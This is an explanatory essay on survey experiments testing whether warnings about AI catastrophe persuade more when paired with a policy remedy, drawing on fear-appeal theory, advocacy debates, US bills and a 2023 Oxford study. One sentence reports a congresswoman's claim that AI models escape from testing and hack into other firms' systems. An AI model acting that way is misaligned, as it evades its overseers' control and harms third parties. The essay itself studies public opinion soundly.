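# Warnings about AI catastrophe with and without a policy remedy: what message experiments show

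## What the experiments vary and what they measure

Since about 2023, researchers, company executives and advocacy groups have warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe: an engineered epidemic, a crippling cyberattack, the loss of human control over AI systems or, at worst, human extinction. Some of these warnings stop at the danger. Others go on to name a policy that would reduce it. Researchers can test what the added policy does by showing the two kinds of message to different people and comparing their answers. Here is an invented pair:

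> AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than any human expert. Many leading scientists fear that such systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

> AI companies are racing to build systems more capable than any human expert. Many leading scientists fear that such systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe that kills millions of people. Congress can reduce this danger by requiring companies to pass independent safety tests before they release their most powerful models.

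The experiments compare a threat-only message, which warns of AI catastrophe, with a paired message, which repeats the warning word for word and adds a sentence proposing a policy remedy. They measure whether the added sentence raises support for regulating AI, whether it reduces fatalism (the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome), and whether it makes the threat seem smaller.

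Public warnings about AI appear both with and without a policy remedy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), it began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. It named no policy. A press release of November 2026, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), pairs a warning with a remedy. In it, Jacobs warned that AI developers set their own rules even as their models escape from testing and hack into other firms' systems, and she proposed a bill in response.

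The size of the harm varies too. The 2023 statement concerns extinction. The July 2026 text of a bill before Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Two experiments on "AI catastrophe" may therefore have warned people about harms of very different sizes.

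### Four remedies and their legal status

Under licensing, a company could not release a powerful model until a regulator had approved it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly argued for licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Licensing is not law in the United States, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reviewed the bills before Congress as of 4 December 2026 and found a full licensing regime in one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

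Mandatory safety testing would require developers to have their models examined for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Unlike licensing, it need not end in a decision to permit or forbid release, though most current proposals combine the two. All three major bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs was promoting and which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent organisations. An earlier Senate bill would have made testing by the Department of Energy compulsory before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

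The rules already in force in the United States are milder. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House finalised a federal testing framework in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and officials had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also made a voluntary pledge to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

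Compute limits would cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. None of the three major bills itself sets such a cap. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let a federal testing centre set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing a model, and computing power is one of those inputs. The earlier Senate bill contains a compute threshold, which determines which developers must submit to testing but does not limit how much computing power they may use.

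An international treaty would bind several countries to the same rules, so that none of them could gain by racing ahead while the others held back. No treaty limits the development of the most powerful models. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but a dialogue commits neither side to a limit. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

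The state of legislation affects how people read a message. In a 2023 experiment, a sentence proposing a remedy described a hypothetical policy, but at the end of 2026 the same sentence may remind readers of a particular bill and the party or politician behind it.

### The two-by-two design

An experiment with a two-by-two factorial design tests every combination of warning and remedy. One group reads only the warning, another reads only the remedy, a third reads both, and a control group reads neither. The control group usually gets an unrelated text or no text.

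The experiments randomly assign what each participant reads, because different groups of people can respond differently to the same words. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the 2023 extinction sentence, which pollsters had turned into a survey question. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same sentence. The results differed because the people, the date and the setting differed. If one of those groups had also read a different message, its effect could not have been separated from the effects of those other differences. Random assignment spreads politics, education and earlier worry about AI evenly across the four groups, apart from chance, so any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the messages.

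The control group shows where opinion stands when people have read nothing. A pre-post study tries to get the same information by questioning people before and after they hear a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses this design for an event at Harvard. Without a control group, a pre-post study cannot rule out that people changed their answers for some other reason, such as the first questionnaire making them think about the subject.

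Suppose now that an experiment with all four groups produced the following figures. They are invented.

| Share supporting AI regulation (invented) | No remedy | Remedy | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Warning | 66% | 69% | +3 |

The bottom row is the relevant comparison for an advocate who has already decided to warn people and is considering whether to add a policy. The paired message gets 69% and the threat-only message gets 66%, so including the policy adds 3 points.

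Other comparisons in the table measure different things. The paired message beats the control group by 9 points, but the warning alone would have produced 6 of them. An experiment with only those two groups could not show whether the remedy had contributed. Averaging the remedy's effect across the two rows gives a "main effect" of 4 points, a figure that research papers often report. This average mixes people who read the warning with people who did not, and here it overstates what the remedy adds to a warning, which is 3 points.

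The gap between the two rows is the interaction: the effect of the remedy with a warning, minus its effect without one.

(69 − 66) − (65 − 60) = 3 − 5 = −2

Put another way, if the two effects simply added up, the paired message would reach 60 + 6 + 5 = 71%. It reaches 69%, which is 2 points short. A negative interaction does not mean that the remedy backfired. The paired message is still the best of the four. For the remedy to do harm, support in the paired group would have to fall below the 66% that the warning achieves alone. (A 2-point interaction is also far too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect.)

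The remedy may add less after a warning because the warning changes how people take the remedy, and psychologists have competing theories about that. But a ceiling effect can produce exactly these figures even if the warning doesn't change how people respond to the remedy. If a quarter of the public will never support AI regulation, and 60 out of every 100 people support it already, only 15 are open to persuasion. The remedy alone wins over a third of those 15, which raises support by 5 points to 65%. The warning alone wins over 6 of the 15, which raises support to 66% and leaves 9 people open to persuasion. If the remedy is then added and wins over a third of those 9, support rises by 3 points to 69%. The remedy is equally persuasive in both cases, but it adds less after the warning because fewer people are left to persuade.

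American support for AI regulation is already high before any message is shown. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, 78% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, and 8% chose no regulation. The institute argues for public oversight of AI, and its questions had voters choose between two stated positions, so the exact level depends on its wording. In its earlier polls, reported in *New Polling* (2026), 81% preferred guardrails both in ten toss-up House districts and in eight states, most with competitive Senate races. An experiment that started at 80% support could hardly find a large increase from any message. Researchers can leave more room for change by asking a question that draws less support, since support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings in the June poll. They can also offer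 a scale, so that a move from "somewhat support" to "strongly support" counts as a change.

The "no remedy" messages also need careful wording, because leaving a remedy out is different from telling people that there is none. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows how large the difference can be, though its survey experiment was not about catastrophe. Participants imagined working at a technology company whose largest AI model, they had come to believe, had subjective experience, and said whether they supported the project. The scenario had a control version, a version without safeguards and a version with them. Among AI researchers, 54% supported the project in the control version and 22% in the version without safeguards, with just under 180 people answering each. A threat-only message that included the line "and nobody has a plan" might lower people's hopes in the same way,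 which would make a remedy look more powerful than it is when the two messages are compared.

### The outcomes

Support for regulation is only one of the things that an experiment of this kind can measure. Five outcomes matter here.

Risk perception is how likely or how serious a person judges the threat to be. A message can change one of these judgments without changing the other. For example, someone may come to believe that an AI catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, without believing it is more likely.

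Perceived efficacy combines two beliefs, that a remedy would work and that people or governments can carry it out. For example, a reader may be sure that a treaty would prevent disaster if every major power obeyed it, but equally sure that no major power will sign.

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled, which is broader than doubt about one remedy. Someone who thinks licensing is useless but has great faith in compute limits is not a fatalist. People can also believe a disaster is very likely without being fatalists, if they think it can be prevented.

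Policy support is how far a person favours a policy. Researchers can ask about regulation in general or about the remedy that the message named, and a paired message could easily change support for that remedy without changing support for regulation in general. Answers also depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% wanted to ban a local data center when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. A difference in support between two messages therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question.

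Action measures cover what people do after seeing the message, such as signing a petition, writing to a member of Congress or giving money. Many surveys ask only what people intend to do, which takes little effort to answer.

These outcomes don't necessarily change together. A frightening message can raise both risk perception and fatalism, and readers who come to think disaster is certain may see little point in a new law. Adding a remedy might reduce their fatalism but still leave them inactive because they assume the government is handling the problem. It might also raise support among people who like the policy and lead people who dislike it to doubt the danger.

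People's estimates of the overall risk can fall even when they think unregulated AI is as dangerous as before. Another invented reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they require safety tests. The reader initially gives the tests a 10% chance of becoming law, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5%, or 18.5%. After a paired message, the reader gives the law a 40% chance, and the overall risk drops to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5%, or 14%, although the reader still puts the risk without the law at 20%. Researchers who ask only "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" would record a fall of 4.5 percentage points and might conclude that the remedy had made the threat seem smaller. They would also need to ask about the risk if governments do nothing to tell whether the reader sees AI as less dangerous or the law as more likely.

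## Three views of what a remedy does to a warning

Researchers and advocates disagree about what adding a policy remedy does to a warning about AI catastrophe. Some think a frightening message fails without a remedy. Others think the public mainly lacks awareness of the danger, and that a policy, especially a mild one, interferes with the warning. A third group would keep the policy and leave out the catastrophe. Few of these people had a factorial experiment in mind when they wrote, so what they would expect from one is partly inferred from their arguments.

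### A warning needs a remedy

This view comes from research on fear appeals, messages that frighten people to persuade them. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation for why some of these messages work and others backfire. Witte applied it to environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

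According to Witte's extended parallel process model, people who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it isn't, they ignore it. Otherwise, they ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. As long as this perceived efficacy outweighs the perceived threat, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes or behaviour. Once the threat outweighs it, they try to control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the message as manipulation. The model therefore predicts that a paired message will work better than a threat-only message if readers take the threat seriously and believe in the remedy.

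In one of Witte's examples, about skin cancer, people who think sunscreen will protect them plan to wear it, while people who think it is too late try not to think about cancer. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Feinberg and Willer tested a related claim with warnings about global warming.

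Witte expects people to feel great fear and little control when they find a hazard both dreadful and unfamiliar, as with nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology. AI catastrophe shares both features. Witte recounts that European governments tried to reassure people after the Chernobyl disaster that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened and 43% about prevention and the effects of radiation. Witte concludes that people wanted a sense of control, which the reassurances did not give them. However, the poll did not measure how people reacted once they had the information they wanted.

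If the threat grows while efficacy stays the same, people eventually reach what Witte calls the critical point, where they stop trying to reduce the danger and start managing their fear. So a remedy that reassures someone worried about a cyberattack may not be enough for someone who has just read about human extinction.

Some AI campaigners have reached a similar conclusion without citing the theory. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, said the task was less to convince people that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". Writers on AI governance have applied Witte's model to officials, arguing that legislators who fear AI but doubt that any regulator could contain it will put off a decision.

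US Vice President J.D. Vance gave an answer that fits this pattern. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue. A warning that proposed a pause by the United States alone would do little to reassure someone who reasons this way, but a treaty that also bound China might answer the objection.

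Witte built the model around remedies that individuals can carry out themselves, such as wearing sunscreen or testing their homes for radon, but individuals can't carry out a treaty. The sentence "Congress can reduce this danger by requiring safety tests" gives readers a reason to think disaster is avoidable without giving them anything to do. A message that pairs a warning with a policy remedy might therefore also need to ask readers to call their representative before it raised the kind of efficacy Witte describes.

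A threat-only message does not necessarily leave readers without hope, either. Witte notes that people who get no information about a remedy fall back on what they already believe. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll already favoured mandatory safety standards, so many Americans may supply a remedy for themselves. (Preferring safety standards is not the same as believing that Congress will pass them, or that they would work.)

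Witte's definition of failure also differs from a campaigner's. Witte classes "angry protests" by people living next to a nuclear reactor as fear control, alongside denial. For an advocate of AI regulation, an angry protest might be the goal. A threat-only message could therefore fail by Witte's standard while raising support for regulation.

The model also predicts that a remedy matters more to people who have read a convincing warning than to people who have not. In 1988, for example, US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not feel threatened. A factorial design could test this prediction by looking for a positive interaction between warning and remedy, but a ceiling effect works in the opposite direction and could hide it.

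### A remedy adds nothing or does harm

Advocates of blunt warnings believe that most people have heard little about AI catastrophe and readily take it seriously once they do. Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, argues that polls already show broad support across parties for treating AI as an existential threat, if "their attention is directed to it." Ruthenis thinks the trouble is that most people think of AI as a chatbot and assume programmers wrote all of its code by hand. An advocate with thirty seconds of someone's attention would do better to correct those beliefs than to argue for a policy the listener probably favours.

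Ruthenis adds that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially the first time, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. If that is right, a disputed policy could do the most damage in the first message someone hears, when the warning alone would have had its best chance of persuading them.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) divides advocacy into attention, information, persuasion and action. Alfour's campaign group, ControlAI, mostly skips persuasion because people already care about staying alive. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. One reader replied that only 35 of the signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and that of five MPs picked at random from the list, four appeared to have said nothing publicly about superintelligence. Another objected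 that signing is easy, and that lawmakers would need much more persuading before they passed a law that cost companies money.

The figure of 112 is even weaker evidence about the effect of leaving out the remedy. ControlAI's campaign calls for binding regulation, so the lawmakers were responding to a warning paired with a remedy, and no comparable group received the warning alone.

Policymakers need the same basic information, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, only one mentioned "takeover". The essay also describes a joint submission from about ten organisations that named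 no specific risk, because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about the risk would dismiss the rest. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own, which named the risks. Even so, the author thinks it sometimes makes sense to leave catastrophic risk out of a first meeting, if officials could accept a recommendation without understanding that risk.

The argument so far is that a remedy wastes attention. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further in *A case for courage* and argues that a weak remedy undermines the warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, he says, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction and to propose strong regulation. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it.

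Soares thinks that politicians took the bill for an attempt to protect established companies from competition. He argues that anyone who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports, so the mild request made the warning look "fishy". One of the bill's authors concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both explanations. The two views also concern different outcomes, since a mild remedy could help a bill pass and still weaken the public's belief in the danger.

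A remedy could also reassure people too much. According to the CeSIA essay, officials tend to assume that the companies building AI must know how to make it safe, and they need to hear that no one is handling the problem. A warning that ends with a sensible-sounding law could suggest that someone is handling it, particularly to readers who mistake a proposal for a rule already in force. This is a conjecture, and the essay does not test it.

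Other readers may dislike the policy and therefore doubt the threat as well, an effect called solution aversion that Campbell and Kay studied in experiments on climate change. Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and Vance saying that it would entrench the largest technology companies. These objections to the remedy are consistent with solution aversion, but people who had never believed in the danger would raise them too.

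None of these advocates recommends silence about policy. Alfour wants lawmakers to hear about "the policy solutions" together with the extinction risk, and counts a House of Lords debate on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence among ControlAI's successes. Alfour also says that lawmakers who accept the danger may not know what to do about it, which Witte would call a problem of efficacy, and that campaigners must find a specific action for each of them.

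The CeSIA essay says a serious international regime, or even a national one, would probably remove most of the risk. It cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction.

Soares wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, pairs its warning with proposals for doing so. The MIRI essay cites the book's reception as evidence that bluntness works. Of seven national security professionals the authors approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified endorsement. The qualified endorsement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who doubted that AI would lead to extinction but praised the book's "important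 proposals for global guardrails". At least one reader therefore valued the remedy more than the warning. The reception supports talking openly about extinction, but because the book includes a remedy, it cannot show that people respond better when nobody mentions one.

### Catastrophe is the dispensable part

Critics have objected to extinction warnings for two different reasons. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), published after the Center for AI Safety's statement, argued that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from more pressing problems, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction but think that saying so is a poor way to get the public to demand regulation.

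They give three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and reject the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

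Trippenbach and colleagues contrast this with the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with a chatbot. Any parent can imagine such a loss, and a vivid case makes the danger seem more common. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories of this kind spread in August 2025. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, had Americans compare short messages on six themes, and existential risk scored lowest.

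They favour remedies that would also fit a warning about extinction: mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Lawmakers might adopt these measures out of concern about chatbots and suicide, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They suggest that environmental policy grew in a similar way, from separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

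Trippenbach and colleagues do not assume this will happen by itself, because campaigns might win only age limits or parental controls. Those could "pacify public concern" and leave governments no better able to prevent a catastrophe. Advocates of blunt warnings also worry that remedies reassure people, but the reassurance Trippenbach and colleagues describe would come from a law that had passed.

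Some campaigners defend the approach as coalition-building. In the Transformer article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw crowds that protests about extinction cannot. McCoy says that caring about those things doesn't mean people "don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, calls nearer harms "side roads" to the same destination. Sherman would start with all the worries a family might have, such as the father's office job, the data centre behind the school and their teenager's use of ChatGPT.

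The commentator Anton Leicht replies, in the same article, that a movement that takes up every concern could lose the most important one. Popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres do not necessarily make good policy. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* adds that regulation passed for other reasons can make further regulation against extinction harder to achieve. McCoy answers that Congress will regulate AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will decide what the law contains.

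Soares raises more basic objections in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* People notice when advocates argue for something other than what worries them, and then trust them less. Advocates probably don't need to avoid the subject, either. Soares recalls a dinner at which guests raised the risk of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that his own fear was of superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years. Time may also be too short to lead the public from small worries to large ones. And a law that suits deepfakes, or even bioterrorism, would do little to stop companies building superintelligence. This last objection is weaker against mandatory testing with a power to block release than against age limits on chatbots.

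The psychological case also lacks direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates in warnings about AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a counterexample themselves, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with changing public opinion. They explain its success by the memory of Hiroshima and of bombed European cities, which made nuclear war feel real. But the film reminded viewers of death at least as forcefully as a warning about AI does. If it succeeded anyway, fear of death is not enough to make a warning fail, and the lack of a familiar reference point would have to be the main reason warnings about AI fail.

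Witte agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues that frightened people can respond with denial. Witte would address this by adding a remedy that people believe in, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues would replace the threat with one that people find easier to face.

### Where the views part

The table shows what each view implies about adding a remedy to a warning of AI catastrophe. The answers for blunt warnings combine arguments from several advocates. The answers for nearer harms are the most speculative, because Trippenbach and colleagues do not discuss paired and threat-only messages.

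| Question | Warnings need remedies | Warn bluntly | Start from nearer harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paired message win more support for regulation than the threat-only message? | Yes, if readers believe the remedy would work | No, and it may win less if the remedy is weak or unpopular | Hardly, because readers dismiss both |
| Does it reduce fatalism? | Yes | Hardly, because most readers lack awareness, not hope | Hardly |
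| What does it do to the perceived threat? | Raises it, because fewer readers resort to denial | Lowers it, or leaves it unchanged if the remedy is strong enough | Hardly changes it |
| Which remedy works best? | One that looks achievable | One drastic enough to match the danger | One that addresses a harm people already see |
| Does the message need to mention catastrophe? | No, any threat that readers take seriously and personally will do | Yes | No |

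The predictions about perceived threat are the hardest to reconcile. If pairing a warning with a remedy lowers perceived threat, comparing the remedy's opponents and supporters should show why. Solution aversion would lower it mainly among opponents, while a belief that the danger is under control could lower it among supporters too. Either pattern would have to appear in people's estimates of the risk if governments do nothing, not just in their estimates of the overall risk.

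The fatalism results for the threat-only group matter as much as those for the paired group. If people who read the warning alone are no more fatalistic than people who read nothing, the warning has caused little fatalism for a remedy to reduce. A paired message might still win more support, but Witte's explanation for that would look doubtful.

Witte's model and Soares's argument both imply that an annual safety report is too weak a remedy for a threat of extinction. Witte would expect readers to feel that the remedy is hopeless, while Soares would expect them to distrust the person proposing it, so an experiment could test the two views by asking readers about both reactions. The views differ more clearly on a treaty. It is drastic enough to suit the danger, as Soares wants, but readers who doubt that the United States and China would keep to it may find it no more comforting than the warning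 alone.

Comparing a warning paired with a remedy to a warning alone cannot show whether the message should mention catastrophe, because both versions mention it. Testing that requires another group, which reads about the same remedy as a response to lost jobs or harm to children.

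## The closest test so far: frightening, hopeful and mixed articles about AI catastrophe

Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran an experiment that comes close to comparing a threat-only message with one that pairs the threat with a policy remedy. In 2023 Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about the risks of AI, and the control group read none of them.

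All three articles explained that AI seems to be advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses them or they escape human control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article combined the two, moving from fear to hope.

The fear article is a threat-only message, and the mixed article comes closest to pairing a threat with a remedy. The hope article also contains a warning, so it differs from the mixed article mainly in tone and emphasis. Nobody read about the efforts without also reading about the danger, so the experiment lacks the remedy-only group of a two-by-two design and cannot measure the interaction between warning and remedy.

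Efforts to reduce the risks of AI can include technical research and companies' own precautions as well as policy remedies such as laws. A reader who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has a reason for hope, but no particular reason to want Congress to act.

After reading, participants reported the emotions they had felt and answered questions about the risks and policy. Roniger also measured how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be.

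### What the articles changed

Roniger asked participants to rate existential risk and large-scale risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and to estimate how likely each was within five years and within ten. The fear article, which covered only risks, raised risk perception most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The differences between the groups were statistically significant on every measure of existential risk. Readers of the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to rate existential risk at 1, and 9% of them rated it at 7, compared with 2% of the control group.

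Witte's model predicts the reverse order for readers who take the threat seriously and believe in the remedy. But Roniger asked only about the overall risk, so some readers of the hope article may have thought AI just as dangerous as other readers did but expected the efforts to succeed. Readers of the hope article may also have been less worried because they had read less about the danger, since part of the article covered remedies and, unless it was longer, this left less space for the warning.

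To measure support for regulation, Roniger used a question from a 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The question asked whether people would support a federal agency regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. All three articles raised support significantly above the control group's. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three articles were not significant and could be due to chance.

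This result does not show that adding a remedy wins more support for regulation, but groups of roughly 300 people are too small to rule out a modest difference. The question may also have narrowed the gap, because it described an agency modelled on the FDA, so even people who had read only about risks learned of a remedy before answering. Outside a survey, people who read a threat-only message may never hear of such an agency.

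The results for a pause were different. Roniger gave readers a short overview of different opinions about a six-month moratorium on certain AI development, then asked for their own view. The fear article raised support most. Readers were more likely to support the pause if they had felt more fear, and less likely if they had felt more hope. Older people and women also supported it more.

Readers who believe that promising efforts are under way might well see less need to stop development but still welcome a regulator. A hopeful account of remedies could therefore weaken support for drastic measures without reducing support for moderate ones. Roniger did not test this explanation, but the pattern gives advocates of a pause, such as Soares, a reason to be wary of reassuring remedies. It is weaker evidence about messages that offer the pause itself as the remedy, because they would not suggest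 that present efforts are enough.

Finally, participants said whether they intended to look for more information about the risks of AI, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. Readers of the fear article and of the hope article had significantly stronger intentions than the control group, but the effects were small. Roniger did not follow up to see what people did.

### How emotions and efficacy might explain the results

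Random assignment shows that an article changed people's answers, but not why. To investigate the reasons, Roniger used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a message among the beliefs or feelings through which it may have worked. Each of these is called a mediator. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the message changes the mediator, for example how much more effective regulation seems to people who read the hope article than to people who read the fear article.
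2. Estimate how strongly the mediator goes with the outcome among people who read the same article, for example how much more readers support an agency for each extra point of perceived efficacy.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The product is the indirect effect, the part of the message's effect that the analysis credits to that mediator.

Roniger found that the articles affected risk perception mainly through fear. Readers also found the fear article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect on risk perception.

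People who felt more fear supported the regulatory agency more, yet support was no lower after the hope article than after the fear article. Roniger attributes this at least partly to the hope article's credibility and to its readers' greater faith in regulation. The invented figures below compare the hope article with the fear article on seven-point scales to show how these effects can offset each other.

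| Mediator (invented figures) | Change in the mediator | Extra support per point of the mediator | Indirect effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.10 |
| Perceived efficacy of regulation | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.10 |

The hope article lowers support by a tenth of a point because it frightens people less, and raises it by two tenths because it makes regulation seem more effective. Greater fear predicts greater support in these figures, even though the less frightening article produces more support overall.

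Roniger concludes that conveying the effectiveness of regulation seems to matter even more than fear in building support for it. This finding bears most directly on whether to name a remedy, but it rests on weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups. Roniger randomly assigned the articles, so the first step of the calculation compares groups that differed beforehand only by chance. But researchers can't randomly assign how effective a reader thinks regulation would be, so the second step compares people who came to believe in regulation with people who did not, and those people may already have differed before reading the articles.

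Trust in government is one example. Suppose that people who trust the government rate the efficacy of regulation at 5 and their support for it at 6, while people who distrust the government rate them at 3 and 4. Across the sample, each extra point of efficacy goes with an extra point of support. Then suppose an article raises everyone's efficacy rating by half a point but changes nobody's support. The analysis would still estimate an indirect effect of half a point of support (0.5 × 1), which is spurious.

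Party could distort the figures for fear in a similar way. Roniger notes that Republicans perceive higher risks from AI but are less supportive of regulating it, so an analysis that ignored party could understate how much fear raises support for regulation among people of the same party.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. People who already like the idea of an AI agency may say for that reason that regulation works. The two questions are also similar enough that some participants may have treated them as the same question.

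An experiment on a different subject, reported in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shows how much an indirect effect can differ from a message's overall effect. Americans wrote a story with an AI system about cuts to science funding delaying their own medical care. They felt 0.80 standard deviations closer to the issue than people who used the system to write about something unrelated (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Their support for science funding was only 0.10 standard deviations higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet in the mediation analysis, the estimated indirect effect on support through closeness was 0.33.

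If both numbers are right, everything else about the exercise must have lowered support by about 0.23. That is possible, but people who already valued science funding may also have found the story closer to home, which would inflate the indirect effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues say their estimates do not identify a causal route because they did not randomise closeness. They calculated that, to account for the whole indirect effect, an unmeasured influence would have to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and support that their model left unexplained. This check makes the result easier to judge, but it cannot rule out such an influence.

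Roniger also found suggestive indirect effects but no significant difference in support between the articles. This result is a good reason to test perceived efficacy directly, by randomly giving some readers evidence that regulation works. It does not establish that the hope article succeeded because it made regulation look effective.

### Remedy, tone and wording changed together

Even the comparisons between groups do not isolate the effect of the remedy. The hope article differed from the fear article in both content and tone, and either difference could have produced the results. Roniger did not test an article that proposed a remedy without an optimistic tone, such as a warning that only a strictly enforced treaty can prevent disaster, or a hopeful article that proposed no remedy, such as one recalling that humanity has survived other dangerous technologies.

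Each condition also had only one article, so if readers found one opening dull or one example far-fetched, their reaction could be mistaken for an effect of fear or hope. Roniger wrote all three articles to keep them comparable, but accepts that they differed in ways other than their emotional appeal. Roniger used participants' reports of their own emotions to separate the appeal from those differences. This helps confirm that the fear article frightened people, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the emotions people report depend on who they are as well as on what they have read.

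Readers found the fear article less credible, perhaps because it was one-sided, because catastrophe without any prospect of relief sounded exaggerated, or because of some detail in the text. If the one-sidedness was the reason, adding a remedy makes a warning more believable. That would count slightly against Soares's view that a mild remedy undermines a warning, although Soares had politicians in mind, not ordinary readers.

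Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that choosing among statistical methods was hard. It was Roniger's first study of the kind, completed over one summer. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, someone who runs 20 independent tests on messages that have no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result.

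In their experiment on science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues looked for traits that made the writing exercise work better or worse. Six associations passed the usual 5% threshold, two involving age and one each involving familiarity with the subject, distress, income and mental imagery. Only the association with familiarity remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

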